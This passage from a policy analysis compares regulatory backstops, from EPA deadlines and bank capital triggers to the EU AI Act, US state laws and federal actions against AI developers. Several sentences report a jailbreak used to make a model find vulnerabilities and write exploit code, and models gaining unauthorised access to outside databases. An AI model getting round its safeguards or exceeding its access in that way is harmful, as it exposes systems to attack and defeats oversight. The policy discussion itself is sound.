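Officials can also slow the process. In January 2009, EPA found that 37 states had missed deadlines for plans under a 1999 programme on haze in national parks and wilderness areas, according to EPA's *Regulatory Actions*. In December 2025, EPA moved the deadline for the next round of plans from 2028 to 2031 while it reconsiders the underlying rule. For sanctions already under way, EPA's *Status of Active Sanction Clocks under the Clean Air Act* (2026) has a column showing which ones the agency has stayed or deferred.

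### Falling capital at banks

GAO's *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996) estimates that the American banking crisis of the 1980s cost the deposit insurance funds more than $125 billion. Critics blamed regulators for waiting too long to deal with failing banks. In 1991 Congress therefore required regulators to take "prompt corrective action", a set of steps that became more severe as a bank's capital fell. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before the insurance fund has to pay depositors.

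GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the thresholds as they stood after the financial crisis. The first two ratios are capital divided by risk-weighted assets. Tier 1 capital is the part of a bank's capital that consists mainly of shareholders' equity. The leverage ratio is tier 1 capital divided by total assets.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
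| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |

A bank that failed any one of the three tests was undercapitalised and had to carry out a plan to restore its capital. If its tangible equity fell to 2% of total assets, it became critically undercapitalised, and regulators generally had to close it within 90 days.

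Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell below the thresholds, and 270 of them failed. Of the 299 that did not fail, regulators still regarded 223 as undercapitalised or as problem banks at the end of the period, 46 had been dissolved with little or no loss to the fund, and only 30 had recovered. Another 25 banks failed without triggering the process.

All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, and the median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. For the 25 that had bypassed prompt corrective action, the median was 29.1%. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the process lowered losses by one to three percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

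These losses show how poorly the trigger worked. If a bank's books are accurate and regulators close it while it still has equity worth 2% of its assets, the fund should lose nothing. A typical loss of more than a quarter of the assets means that the reported capital was largely fictional, or that the bank collapsed faster than regulators could act. Nearly half of the 270 banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less when they failed.

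Loans go bad before the losses reduce a bank's reported capital. At the end of 2007, bad and overdue loans and repossessed property equalled 3.18% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1% at healthy ones. Regulators often had early warning. Of 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, 82.5% had been on a watch list in the two years before failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But the steps regulators had to take depended on capital, and they were inconsistent in using their discretion to act earlier. GAO recommended that regulators consider adding an earlier trigger, though it acknowledged that a more sensitive one would also catch some healthy banks.

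GAO's comparison covers only banks in serious trouble, so it can't measure how many others the thresholds kept out of trouble. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation said banks often held extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. Regulators also valued the legal duty to close a bank, because local pressure to spare it could be intense. Prompt corrective action may therefore have worked better on healthy banks than its record with failing ones suggests.

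### Automatic budget cuts

In the Budget Control Act of August 2011, Congress used a backstop to put pressure on itself. The act raised the limit on federal borrowing and created a committee of twelve members, six from each party, to agree on savings of at least $1.2 trillion over ten years. If Congress did not enact such a deal by January 15, 2012, automatic cuts would make up the difference. The cuts would be split equally between defence, which Republicans were expected to protect, and other spending, which mattered more to Democrats. Social Security and Medicaid were exempt, and cuts to Medicare payments could not exceed 2%.

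The committee gave up in November 2011. Congress delayed the cuts by two months, and about $85 billion in cuts took effect in March 2013. The threat was severe, automatic and clear to everyone, yet it failed to produce a deal. A Republican who accepted higher taxes, or a Democrat who accepted large cuts to benefits, faced political damage that could exceed the damage from the default. In the compliance condition, D was large but c was larger. Each side could also hope to blame the other if the cuts arrived, or to change them later.

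That hope was justified. In April 2013 the cuts forced air traffic controllers to take unpaid leave, which delayed flights. Within a week both chambers had voted to let the aviation agency move money to end the disruption. Congress did not do the same for people waiting for Head Start places or research grants. It then raised the spending caps for 2014 and 2015, and three later deals raised them for every remaining year to 2021. The backstop saved some money but never forced the bargain it was meant to produce.

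### Voluntary programmes with and without a threat

Voluntary industry programmes are closer to the commitments that AI developers have made. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, a code that American chemical companies adopted through their trade association after the Bhopal disaster. The association did not punish members that fell short. King and Lenox found no sign that the programme made members improve their environmental performance faster, and members improved more slowly than other chemical companies.

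In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see when those that promised to police themselves did so. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions, which complicates the idea that a self-regulation programme needs such a threat.

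The study suggests that a threat can get companies to sign up without doing much to follow through. Regular inspection matters more in that case, because a company that signed under pressure has a motive to do the minimum. The study doesn't show that threats make a given company less sincere, since the facilities that signed after a threat may have been more reluctant to begin with, the willing ones having already volunteered.

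### What made the difference

| Backstop | Severity | How automatic | Trigger | Repeal or delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard waste hammer | High for industry | Fully | A missed date | Little change by Congress, but EPA could allow more time | EPA mostly on time |
| Federal air plan | High | EPA had to write it | A deficient state plan | Congress rescinded California's in 55 days | Rare and late |
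| Air sanctions | Moderate | A fixed clock, which EPA could stay or defer | A deficient state plan | Lifted once the state complied | States usually submitted plans |
| Prompt corrective action | High | Mostly mandatory | Capital ratios, which lagged | Hard for one bank to change | Heavy losses in the crisis |
| Automatic budget cuts | High | Fully | No deal by a set date | Congress changed its own rule repeatedly | No deal |

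The more successful threats were easy for their targets to avoid. A state could avoid sanctions by writing an acceptable plan, and EPA could avoid the hammer by issuing a rule. By contrast, the budget committee had to give up things its members valued more than the programmes under threat, and a bank in a crisis could not raise capital at any reasonable price. Severity doesn't explain the results, since the threat of harsh budget cuts failed, while the threat to withhold some highway money, most of it recoverable, rarely had to be carried out.

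The clean-air case is the closest thing to a test of automatic rules, because the same deficient state plan triggers both sanctions and a federal plan. Congress wrote the sanctions into the statute, so they needed only the passage of time to take effect. The federal plan required EPA to make hundreds of contentious choices first, and EPA delayed until a court intervened. A consequence required by law can still take years if someone has to work out its details after it is triggered.

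Repeal was easiest when the harm was sudden and fell on people with influence. California's industries and delayed airline passengers both got Congress to act within weeks. The waste rules affected many more companies but lasted, perhaps because EPA's own standards had replaced the bans by the time most companies had to comply. Congress relaxed part of the programme in March 1996, but according to the Federal Register (1996), a main purpose was to restore EPA's earlier approach to certain wastewaters after a court ruling required a stricter one.

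### What carries over to frontier AI

The hammer's basic design would transfer well to AI. Congress could order a regulator to issue testing standards by a certain date, and write into the law strict interim standards that would apply if the regulator missed the deadline. Developers that now gain from an unfinished rule would then want the regulator to finish it. Lipton expects lawmakers to be tempted to leave the hard choices on AI to agencies, and warns that without a hammer this may result in almost no regulation.

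The default would probably have to resemble the soft hammer. A ban on all new frontier models would be so disruptive that developers could expect Congress to lift it, as it lifted California's air plan. A rule allowing release only after outside testing and with specified security measures would be easier to leave in force. It would also be less likely to punish developers severely for a delay the regulator caused.

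Writing the default in advance is harder for AI than for waste. Cyanide's toxicity did not change between 1984, when Congress acted, and 1990, but a list of dangerous model capabilities, or a threshold based on computing power, could be out of date within two years. An AI hammer would need an expiry date or a simple way to update it, and either would give lobbyists another chance to influence it. The regulator would also need enough staff. EPA neglected other work to meet its deadlines, and CAISI, which is much smaller, would have less other work to set aside.

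The clean-air timetable would be too slow for AI, because a developer can train and release a new model in less than the 18 months that a state gets before its first sanction. But the sequence is useful: a formal finding, a fixed period to correct the problem, a moderate penalty and then a second one. A version measured in days or weeks would suit a developer that had failed to publish a safety framework or allow an inspection. These breaches are easy to verify and correct, and the clean-air sanctions worked best on breaches of that kind. However, a published framework, like an acceptable air plan, is little evidence of whether the danger has gone down.

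Prompt corrective action tied mandatory steps to a measured level of risk, and the trigger still came too late, even though banks had standard accounts, quarterly reports and regular examinations. This approach would be harder to apply to AI, which has no equivalent of a capital ratio, and a developer may discover a capability only after a model is in use. A more transferable lesson is that regulators saw the warning signs, often more than a year ahead, but had no duty to act on them. When a bank failed, the insurance fund still paid depositors, much as public schemes cover some nuclear and terrorism losses, but no comparable fund exists for harm from frontier AI.

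The small number of developers would make a backstop easier to monitor and to undo. EPA dealt with dozens of states and thousands of waste facilities, so relief for one did not end the programme. If a backstop suspended a model that many businesses used every day, Congress would hear complaints as fast as it did from the airline passengers. The Iran sanctions snapback shows one way to resist this pressure, by requiring those who wanted to stop the sanctions from returning to win a vote. Congress cannot bind itself that firmly, but a narrow first penalty that the developer can quickly end would make repeal less tempting.

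## Which backstops are already in AI law?

The European Union has gone furthest in writing backstops into AI law. Its AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, mostly regulates AI by use, with stricter duties for "high-risk" uses such as remote biometric identification. Companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties, which are strictest for models that pose a "systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on these models through its AI Office and has backstop powers under three articles of the Act.

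| Provision | Preferred arrangement | Trigger | What the Commission may do | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 56(9) | A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models | No finished code by August 2, 2025, or a finding that the code is inadequate | Impose common rules | None specified |
| Article 41 | Technical standards from the European standards bodies | The bodies refuse, run late or deliver something unsuitable, and no standard is expected soon | Write "common specifications" | The Commission repeals them once a standard covers the same duties |
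| Article 93 | Developers comply and manage risks themselves | The Commission thinks a measure "necessary and appropriate" | Demand safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission makes binding |

All three are reserve powers. A missed deadline in the AI Act only lets officials choose whether to act, whereas under the American waste law, the ban on disposal took effect automatically when EPA missed a deadline.

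### The code of practice

The Act sets out developers' duties in broad terms, and the code of practice explains in detail how to meet them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for developers of systemic-risk models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the code's main commitments. A developer must write a safety framework before putting a systemic-risk model on the market. The framework defines tiers of risk by measurable capability, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and the developer estimates when its models will reach it. Signatories also promise to report serious incidents within set deadlines, such as two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption and five days for a serious cybersecurity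 breach.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was due on May 2, 2025. Its 13 independent drafters delivered it on July 10, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). If the code had still been unfinished about three weeks later, Article 56(9) of the EU AI Act would have let the Commission impose its own rules.

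By August 1, 26 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral (Kroet, 2025). Anthropic is also on the European Commission's list. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the rest "overreach". The list included no Chinese companies (TechInformed).

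The evidence that the threat of common rules influenced the drafting is circumstantial, and the evidence that it led companies to sign is weaker. The drafters missed the first deadline, which carried no consequence, but met the second, which carried one. However, developers' legal duties also began on August 2, so everyone involved had another reason to want the guidance by then.

The threat could do much less to make an individual company sign. The triggers in Article 56(9) concern the code itself, so once an adequate code existed, one company's refusal did not make common rules more likely. If many companies had refused, the AI Office might have judged the code inadequate, but Meta could stay out without worrying about that. Common rules would also have applied equally to signatories and holdouts, so the free-riding problem arises here too.

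Companies had more direct reasons to sign. The Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden", according to Andrews, and *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (Reuters, 2025) reported that companies outside the code would not get the same legal certainty. They would have to show in some other way that they met the Act's requirements. The Commission must also consider a developer's commitments under the code when setting a fine. Only signatories get these advantages, so a company can't leave the work to its rivals and still benefit.

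The threat was also weaker because nobody had written the common rules in advance. After the trigger, the Commission would have had to draft them and take them through a committee of national representatives, much as EPA had to write a federal air plan from scratch under the American clean-air law when a state failed to write its own. A developer deciding how hard to bargain over the code could not tell whether the common rules would be stricter or milder than the code, or when they would arrive.

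Article 56(9) still matters because its second trigger is not tied to a date. If the AI Office later finds the code inadequate, perhaps because models have advanced beyond what it covers, the Commission can replace it with common rules. In July 2026, however, the EU removed the Commission's related power to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* shows the deleted text. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), justifies the deletion by stating that codes have only limited legal effect, so formal approval is not strictly necessary.

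As a result, the Commission can replace a bad code, but it can't make a good one binding on a company that refuses to sign. To act against a holdout such as Meta, it must show that the company has breached the Act itself. That may be enough, since the Act's duties also bind companies that haven't signed, but the Commission must argue in each case over what a broadly worded duty means.

### Recalling a model

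Article 93 lets the Commission act on a single model, rather than set rules for the whole industry as under Article 56(9). The Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. This process resembles the lower levels of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

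Oddly, the article sets a stricter condition for demanding safeguards than for ordering a recall, which is a much heavier measure. To demand safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern". A recall need only meet the general requirement that it be necessary and appropriate. The article also sets no time limit and doesn't require a court's approval in advance. The 72-hour order in ARI's blueprint would give an American official less freedom than the Commission has.

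Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, OpenAI's annualised figure in 2025, the maximum would be about $600 million. That is a serious sum, but a developer convinced that its new model will decide the AI race might think it worth paying.

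Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them starts one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). A company that signed the code in the summer of 2025 therefore faced no fine for breaking its promises during the first year. By early December 2026, the Commission had held its powers over new models for four months, too short a time to show how readily it will use them.

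The powers are also weak before a model is released. Article 2(8) in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an archived copy of the original text, exempts research, testing and development before a model is put on the market, and the 2026 amendments did not change this. The Commission can restrict a launch in Europe, but it has little power over a training run or a model that a developer is still testing internally. This backstop therefore comes late if the main danger arises during training.

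The 2026 law gave the AI Office more power over products already on sale. Developers often sell applications built on their own models, and the office is now solely responsible for supervising most of these. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order access to the system. If a company resists an inspection or ignores an order, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the same $20 billion company, that is up to about $2.7 million a day.

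Like the American highway sanctions, this daily charge is moderate and ends when the company complies. It would also be hard to overturn politically, since few customers would complain to a legislature about a software company being fined for hiding its records. The charge is much better suited to getting information than to making a developer give up a valuable product.

### Standards that arrive late

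The Act's rules for high-risk uses are a better test of how the EU behaves when a preferred arrangement fails, because they depended on a deadline that came due. They cover particular uses of AI rather than frontier models as such. The Act requires companies to manage risks, document their systems and meet accuracy requirements, and it leaves the technical detail to the European standards bodies. A company that follows an official standard can presume it has complied with the law.

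Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications itself if it has asked the standards bodies for a standard and they refuse, miss the deadline, neglect fundamental rights or deliver something that doesn't match the request. It can do this only when no official standard is likely within a reasonable period. Companies that follow the specifications are presumed to comply, just as if they had followed an official standard, while others must justify their own solution as at least as good. The article also applies to general-purpose models, so the Commission could use it for frontier developers if it had asked for standards on their duties.

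Article 41 of the EU AI Act has a better exit than the Northern Ireland backstop did. When the Commission publishes the reference to a finished standard, it must repeal its own specifications on the same points. Neither side needs the other's permission, and companies that dislike the specifications have a reason to help finish the standard.

The standards were late, but officials told EU lawmakers that the Commission was not currently considering common specifications, according to MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*. The Commission instead proposed to postpone the duties. Its November 2025 *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, would have started the high-risk duties once standards and other support were ready, or on fixed final dates if they were still late.

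That design would have rewarded delay, whereas a hammer penalizes it. Industry experts help write the standards, and under the proposal, finishing them would have brought their companies' duties forward. A company that disliked the duties would have gained from every month of slow drafting until the final date.

The EU adopted fixed dates that don't depend on when the standards are finished. Parliament approved the text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A company can no longer postpone its duties by delaying the standards. If it believes the dates will hold, it should want the standards finished, because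 otherwise it will have to meet the duties without them.

Companies may not believe the dates. The original Act also had a fixed date, August 2, 2026, and the law that postponed it by 16 months for the listed uses came into force six days before that date. In the compliance condition, each postponement lowers p. The European Union's amending regulation calls on the Commission to have standards and guidance in place "in due time", but sets no consequence if it doesn't. Making Article 41 automatic would have helped. If simple common specifications applied on a set date unless a standard had replaced them, companies would have something to comply with, and late standards would be a weaker argument for another delay.

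### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, only states have passed frontier AI laws so far. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are ordinary regulation, because they cover large frontier developers whether or not anything has gone wrong. But they act as a national backstop while Congress has no law of its own, and they give legal force to the backstops that companies write for themselves.

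SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it. As Zhang and colleagues describe, the framework must explain how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and what precautions it will take when a model passes a threshold. The developer must report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It has similar requirements for frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

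Of the AI laws in Illinois, New York and California, only Illinois's requires outside evaluation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of rules and commitments up to June 2026. Compulsory audits make cosmetic compliance easier to detect. New York's bill originally included such a requirement, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition. California's legislators added one in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. In both states, the final laws only require a developer to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator.

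None of the three laws gives officials the power to shut down a model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS notes that this "kill switch" was among the bill's most controversial provisions and that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains one. The bills that became law were closer to existing industry practice than the most demanding bills, which failed.

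A state can still affect a release indirectly. If a developer's published framework rules out releasing a model without certain safeguards, releasing it anyway would break SB 53. This is an improvement on a purely voluntary promise, but the state is enforcing conditions the company chose. The company has a reason to promise less, because a vague framework carries less legal risk than one with precise conditions for stopping.

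The penalties are small for companies of this size. SB 53, as signed, allows California's attorney general to seek up to $1 million per violation, and the version of RAISE that New York's governor and legislators agreed on caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even a certain $1 million fine would not by itself persuade a developer to adopt a safeguard that costs more. Bad publicity could matter more, and so could the risk that private plaintiffs might use a proven violation against the developer.

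The laws are also exposed to federal action. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with laws the administration considers onerous. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that the federal government generally can't displace these laws without an act of Congress. Under SB 53, California can let a developer meet its duty to report incidents by complying with a federal rule that the state has accepted as equivalent. This option covers only incident reporting, and the rest of the statute would remain in force unless Congress preempted it.

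Supporters of the state laws mostly defend them as a way of learning about the technology. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that transparency requirements are the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 in similar terms. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, and gives government bodies the means to check the companies' claims. Lawmakers can then use the evidence to write better rules.

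The Carnegie report, published in November 2026, suggests that the checks on companies are still being developed. It leaves open basic questions, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should sort incident reports. It recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In the year after the law passed, the risks became less hypothetical as models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

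SB 53's clearest result so far is that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. This makes the requirement harder to remove, since a developer would now have to persuade three legislatures, or Congress. The spread of these laws isn't evidence that the frameworks have made any model safer.

### China's emergency framework

China already requires AI models to pass a check before release, which the American states do not. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering a public generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register its model and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment covers discrimination, reliability and whether the model upholds "core socialist values", among other things. It is an ordinary licensing condition that mainly concerns content and security, so a model could pass despite having capabilities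 that would worry a biological weapons specialist.

China has adapted its general emergency system, which also covers earthquakes and epidemics, to AI. The system's four phases are preparation, early warning, response and recovery. In February 2025 the government added AI security to the risks in its national emergency plan. Guidelines issued that September apply the four phases to generative AI, sort incidents into ten categories and grade them at four levels of severity. These levels give officials graded thresholds for acting, which the recall power in the EU's Article 93 lacks. But they apply only to incidents that have already begun, and the guidelines recommend responses but create no legal penalty for developers that ignore them.

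A separate voluntary framework, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, would apply earlier. Models that approach a "yellow line" get extra safeguards and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on further development or release. Zhang and colleagues argue that regulators should make this kind of policy compulsory and require tests for catastrophic risks. That would be easier to enforce in China, which already assesses models before release, than in California, where a developer can release a model first and answer to the attorney general afterwards.

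## What can the US government do to a developer without a new AI law?

Unlike China, the United States does not require developers to have their models checked before release, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI. Federal officials still have a good deal of power over developers. In 2026, the Defense Department tried to shut Anthropic out of military business, the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline with about 90 minutes' notice, and the White House persuaded six companies to promise outside audits. The first two actions relied on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and the third did not rely on any law.

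### The powers already in law

A memo from LawAI, a legal research institute, lists the existing powers that seem most promising for dealing with a dangerous frontier model. They are the Defense Production Act, the export regulations, the emergency powers behind most economic sanctions, conditions on federal funding, and the Federal Trade Commission's power to protect consumers. The government can also use its position as a large customer.

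The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export certain goods, software or technology. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, so a company may need a licence to share technology with its own foreign staff. The department usually publishes a list of what it controls, but it can also notify a single company that a particular item now needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The act also exempts the department from the public consultation that most regulations need, and closes the usual route for challenging an agency's decision in court.

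This power is fast and severe but narrow. It concerns foreigners, and gives the department no say over what a developer trains or what it sells to Americans. It generally doesn't cover published software, so it is of little use against a model whose weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) anyone can already download. Whether it covers chatbots is also debatable, because someone who uses a hosted model receives its answers but not the model itself.

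The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president make a company accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order to make developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump later rescinded the order.

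The act is better suited to making a company supply something than to making it stop an activity. The regulations also let a supplier reject a priority order if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that a model without its usual restrictions is a product it doesn't sell, and the government could answer that it is the same product with fewer contract conditions. Most of the act's powers also lapse unless Congress keeps renewing them.

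Two procurement statutes deal with supply-chain risk, roughly the danger that an adversary will sabotage a product or spy through it. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive military and intelligence systems. The secretary must first find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must notify Congress. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives the heads of all agencies a similar power, but the supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond, and can appeal directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Neither statute lets the government forbid private customers to use the product.

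Finally, the government can insist on particular terms in its contracts and buy elsewhere if a developer refuses them. The First Amendment limits this power. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government generally can't terminate a contract in retaliation for the contractor's speech on public matters. A developer that doesn't need the government's business can also simply refuse the terms. Meanwhile, the government is becoming more eager to buy AI. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a national security directive that sets deadlines for buying and deploying AI across the military and the intelligence agencies.

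### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department tested several of these powers in a dispute over what the military could do with Anthropic's model, Claude. Since July 2025, Anthropic had held a contract worth up to $200 million that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that AI suppliers allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic would accept most military uses but kept those two exceptions.

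On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to comply. If he refused, the department would end the contract, and it threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude or to declare the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei refused and pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it.

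On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic, a ban that went well beyond both procurement statutes. The formal notice in early March was narrower and covered the use of Claude in the department's own contracts. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

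Anthropic sued in two courts because the two statutes have different routes of appeal. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's directive and the designation under section 3252. She found that the measures were probably "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" for Anthropic's public criticism of the department's position. But on April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The judges gave more weight to the military's control over its suppliers during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.

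Neither ruling was final. Together they left Anthropic shut out of Defense Department contracts but free to sell to other agencies. In August, the Center for American Progress wrote that the administration was still fighting over the designation in federal court.

This mostly failed as leverage. The contract was small enough for Anthropic to lose. The designation was a bigger threat, because many of Anthropic's business customers also sold to the Pentagon and might drop Claude to be safe, but Anthropic still held out. In the compliance condition, c includes more than the money spent on a safeguard. Here it included the trust of staff and customers who had believed Anthropic's promises, and Amodei evidently thought that trust was worth more than the business Anthropic stood to lose. The department never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

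The department had a serious argument that elected officials should decide how the military uses lawful tools and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. It also told the courts that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. That concern is a much stronger reason to find another supplier, which the department was free to do, than to frighten off Anthropic's other customers.

The government was using its leverage to remove the two exceptions, which Anthropic regarded as safeguards. The same powers could make a developer add a safeguard or drop one. Other developers may have concluded that publishing a limit on government use is risky, whatever the courts eventually decide.

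### The letter of June 12

The government soon found that it needed Anthropic, the company it was trying to exclude. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could discover new vulnerabilities in all the leading browsers and operating systems and work out how to attack them. Anthropic itself chose to limit access to a few providers of critical infrastructure, and it committed $100 million to help them repair their systems. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model to the public.

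On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter covering two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an account of the episode by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut both models down for everybody.

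The trigger was a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one on Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models could do the same, and over 80 cybersecurity executives argued in an open letter that the danger was exaggerated.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls almost 20 days later. By then Anthropic had deployed a new classifier, a filter that blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases. CAISI checked it and called it "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also agreed to give the government access to frontier models before release, quickly share information about jailbreaks, set aside computing power for joint research and help develop a security standard for the industry.

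Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not say which changes would count, and other developers could not tell from a deal with one company what the government expected of them. The government gave businesses that depended on the two models no warning before it imposed the controls and no say in lifting them.

On August 3 five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, wrote to Lutnick and other senior officials and asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days. They wanted to know:

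- which standards decide whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability
- which legal powers the administration intends to use, and which agencies evaluate the risk and make the decision
- how a company can challenge a restriction
- how the government will avoid driving customers and allies to Chinese models.

Unlike a proper backstop, the June letter had no trigger announced in advance. A developer can't take precautions against a trigger it doesn't know about, so the most it can do is stay on good terms with the officials who might act.

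Still, the episode is the best evidence so far that the US government can quickly get a frontier developer to improve safety. Anthropic built a filter, and a technical agency confirmed that it worked. It is less clear how much this reduced the danger. If weaker models could produce the same exploit code, a determined attacker had other options while Fable 5 was offline. Nationality is also a poor guide to danger, since an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and the department seems to have used a nationality rule because of the statute it had available. Other commitments, such as giving officials early access to future models, may eventually improve safety, but in July they were mainly concessions to the government.

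The power may also be weaker next time. The letter only covered foreign users, but Anthropic cut off Americans too because it had no way to tell the two groups apart in an hour and a half. A developer that verifies its customers' identity could obey the same letter and keep serving Americans. A block would then be much less damaging, which would reduce the government's leverage.

### Do new models need permission?

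Giving the government early access to a new frontier model is officially voluntary. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, invites developers to provide access for up to 30 days before release and disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. An early unsigned draft would have made government review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access*, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the administration cut the review period from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed.

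The June letter arrived ten days after the order. On June 26 OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, but only for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

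The Center for American Progress concludes that the United States now has a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. The law firm Skadden had already advised companies, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. Another law firm, Spencer Fane, expects government evaluation before release to become standard. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October the government had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

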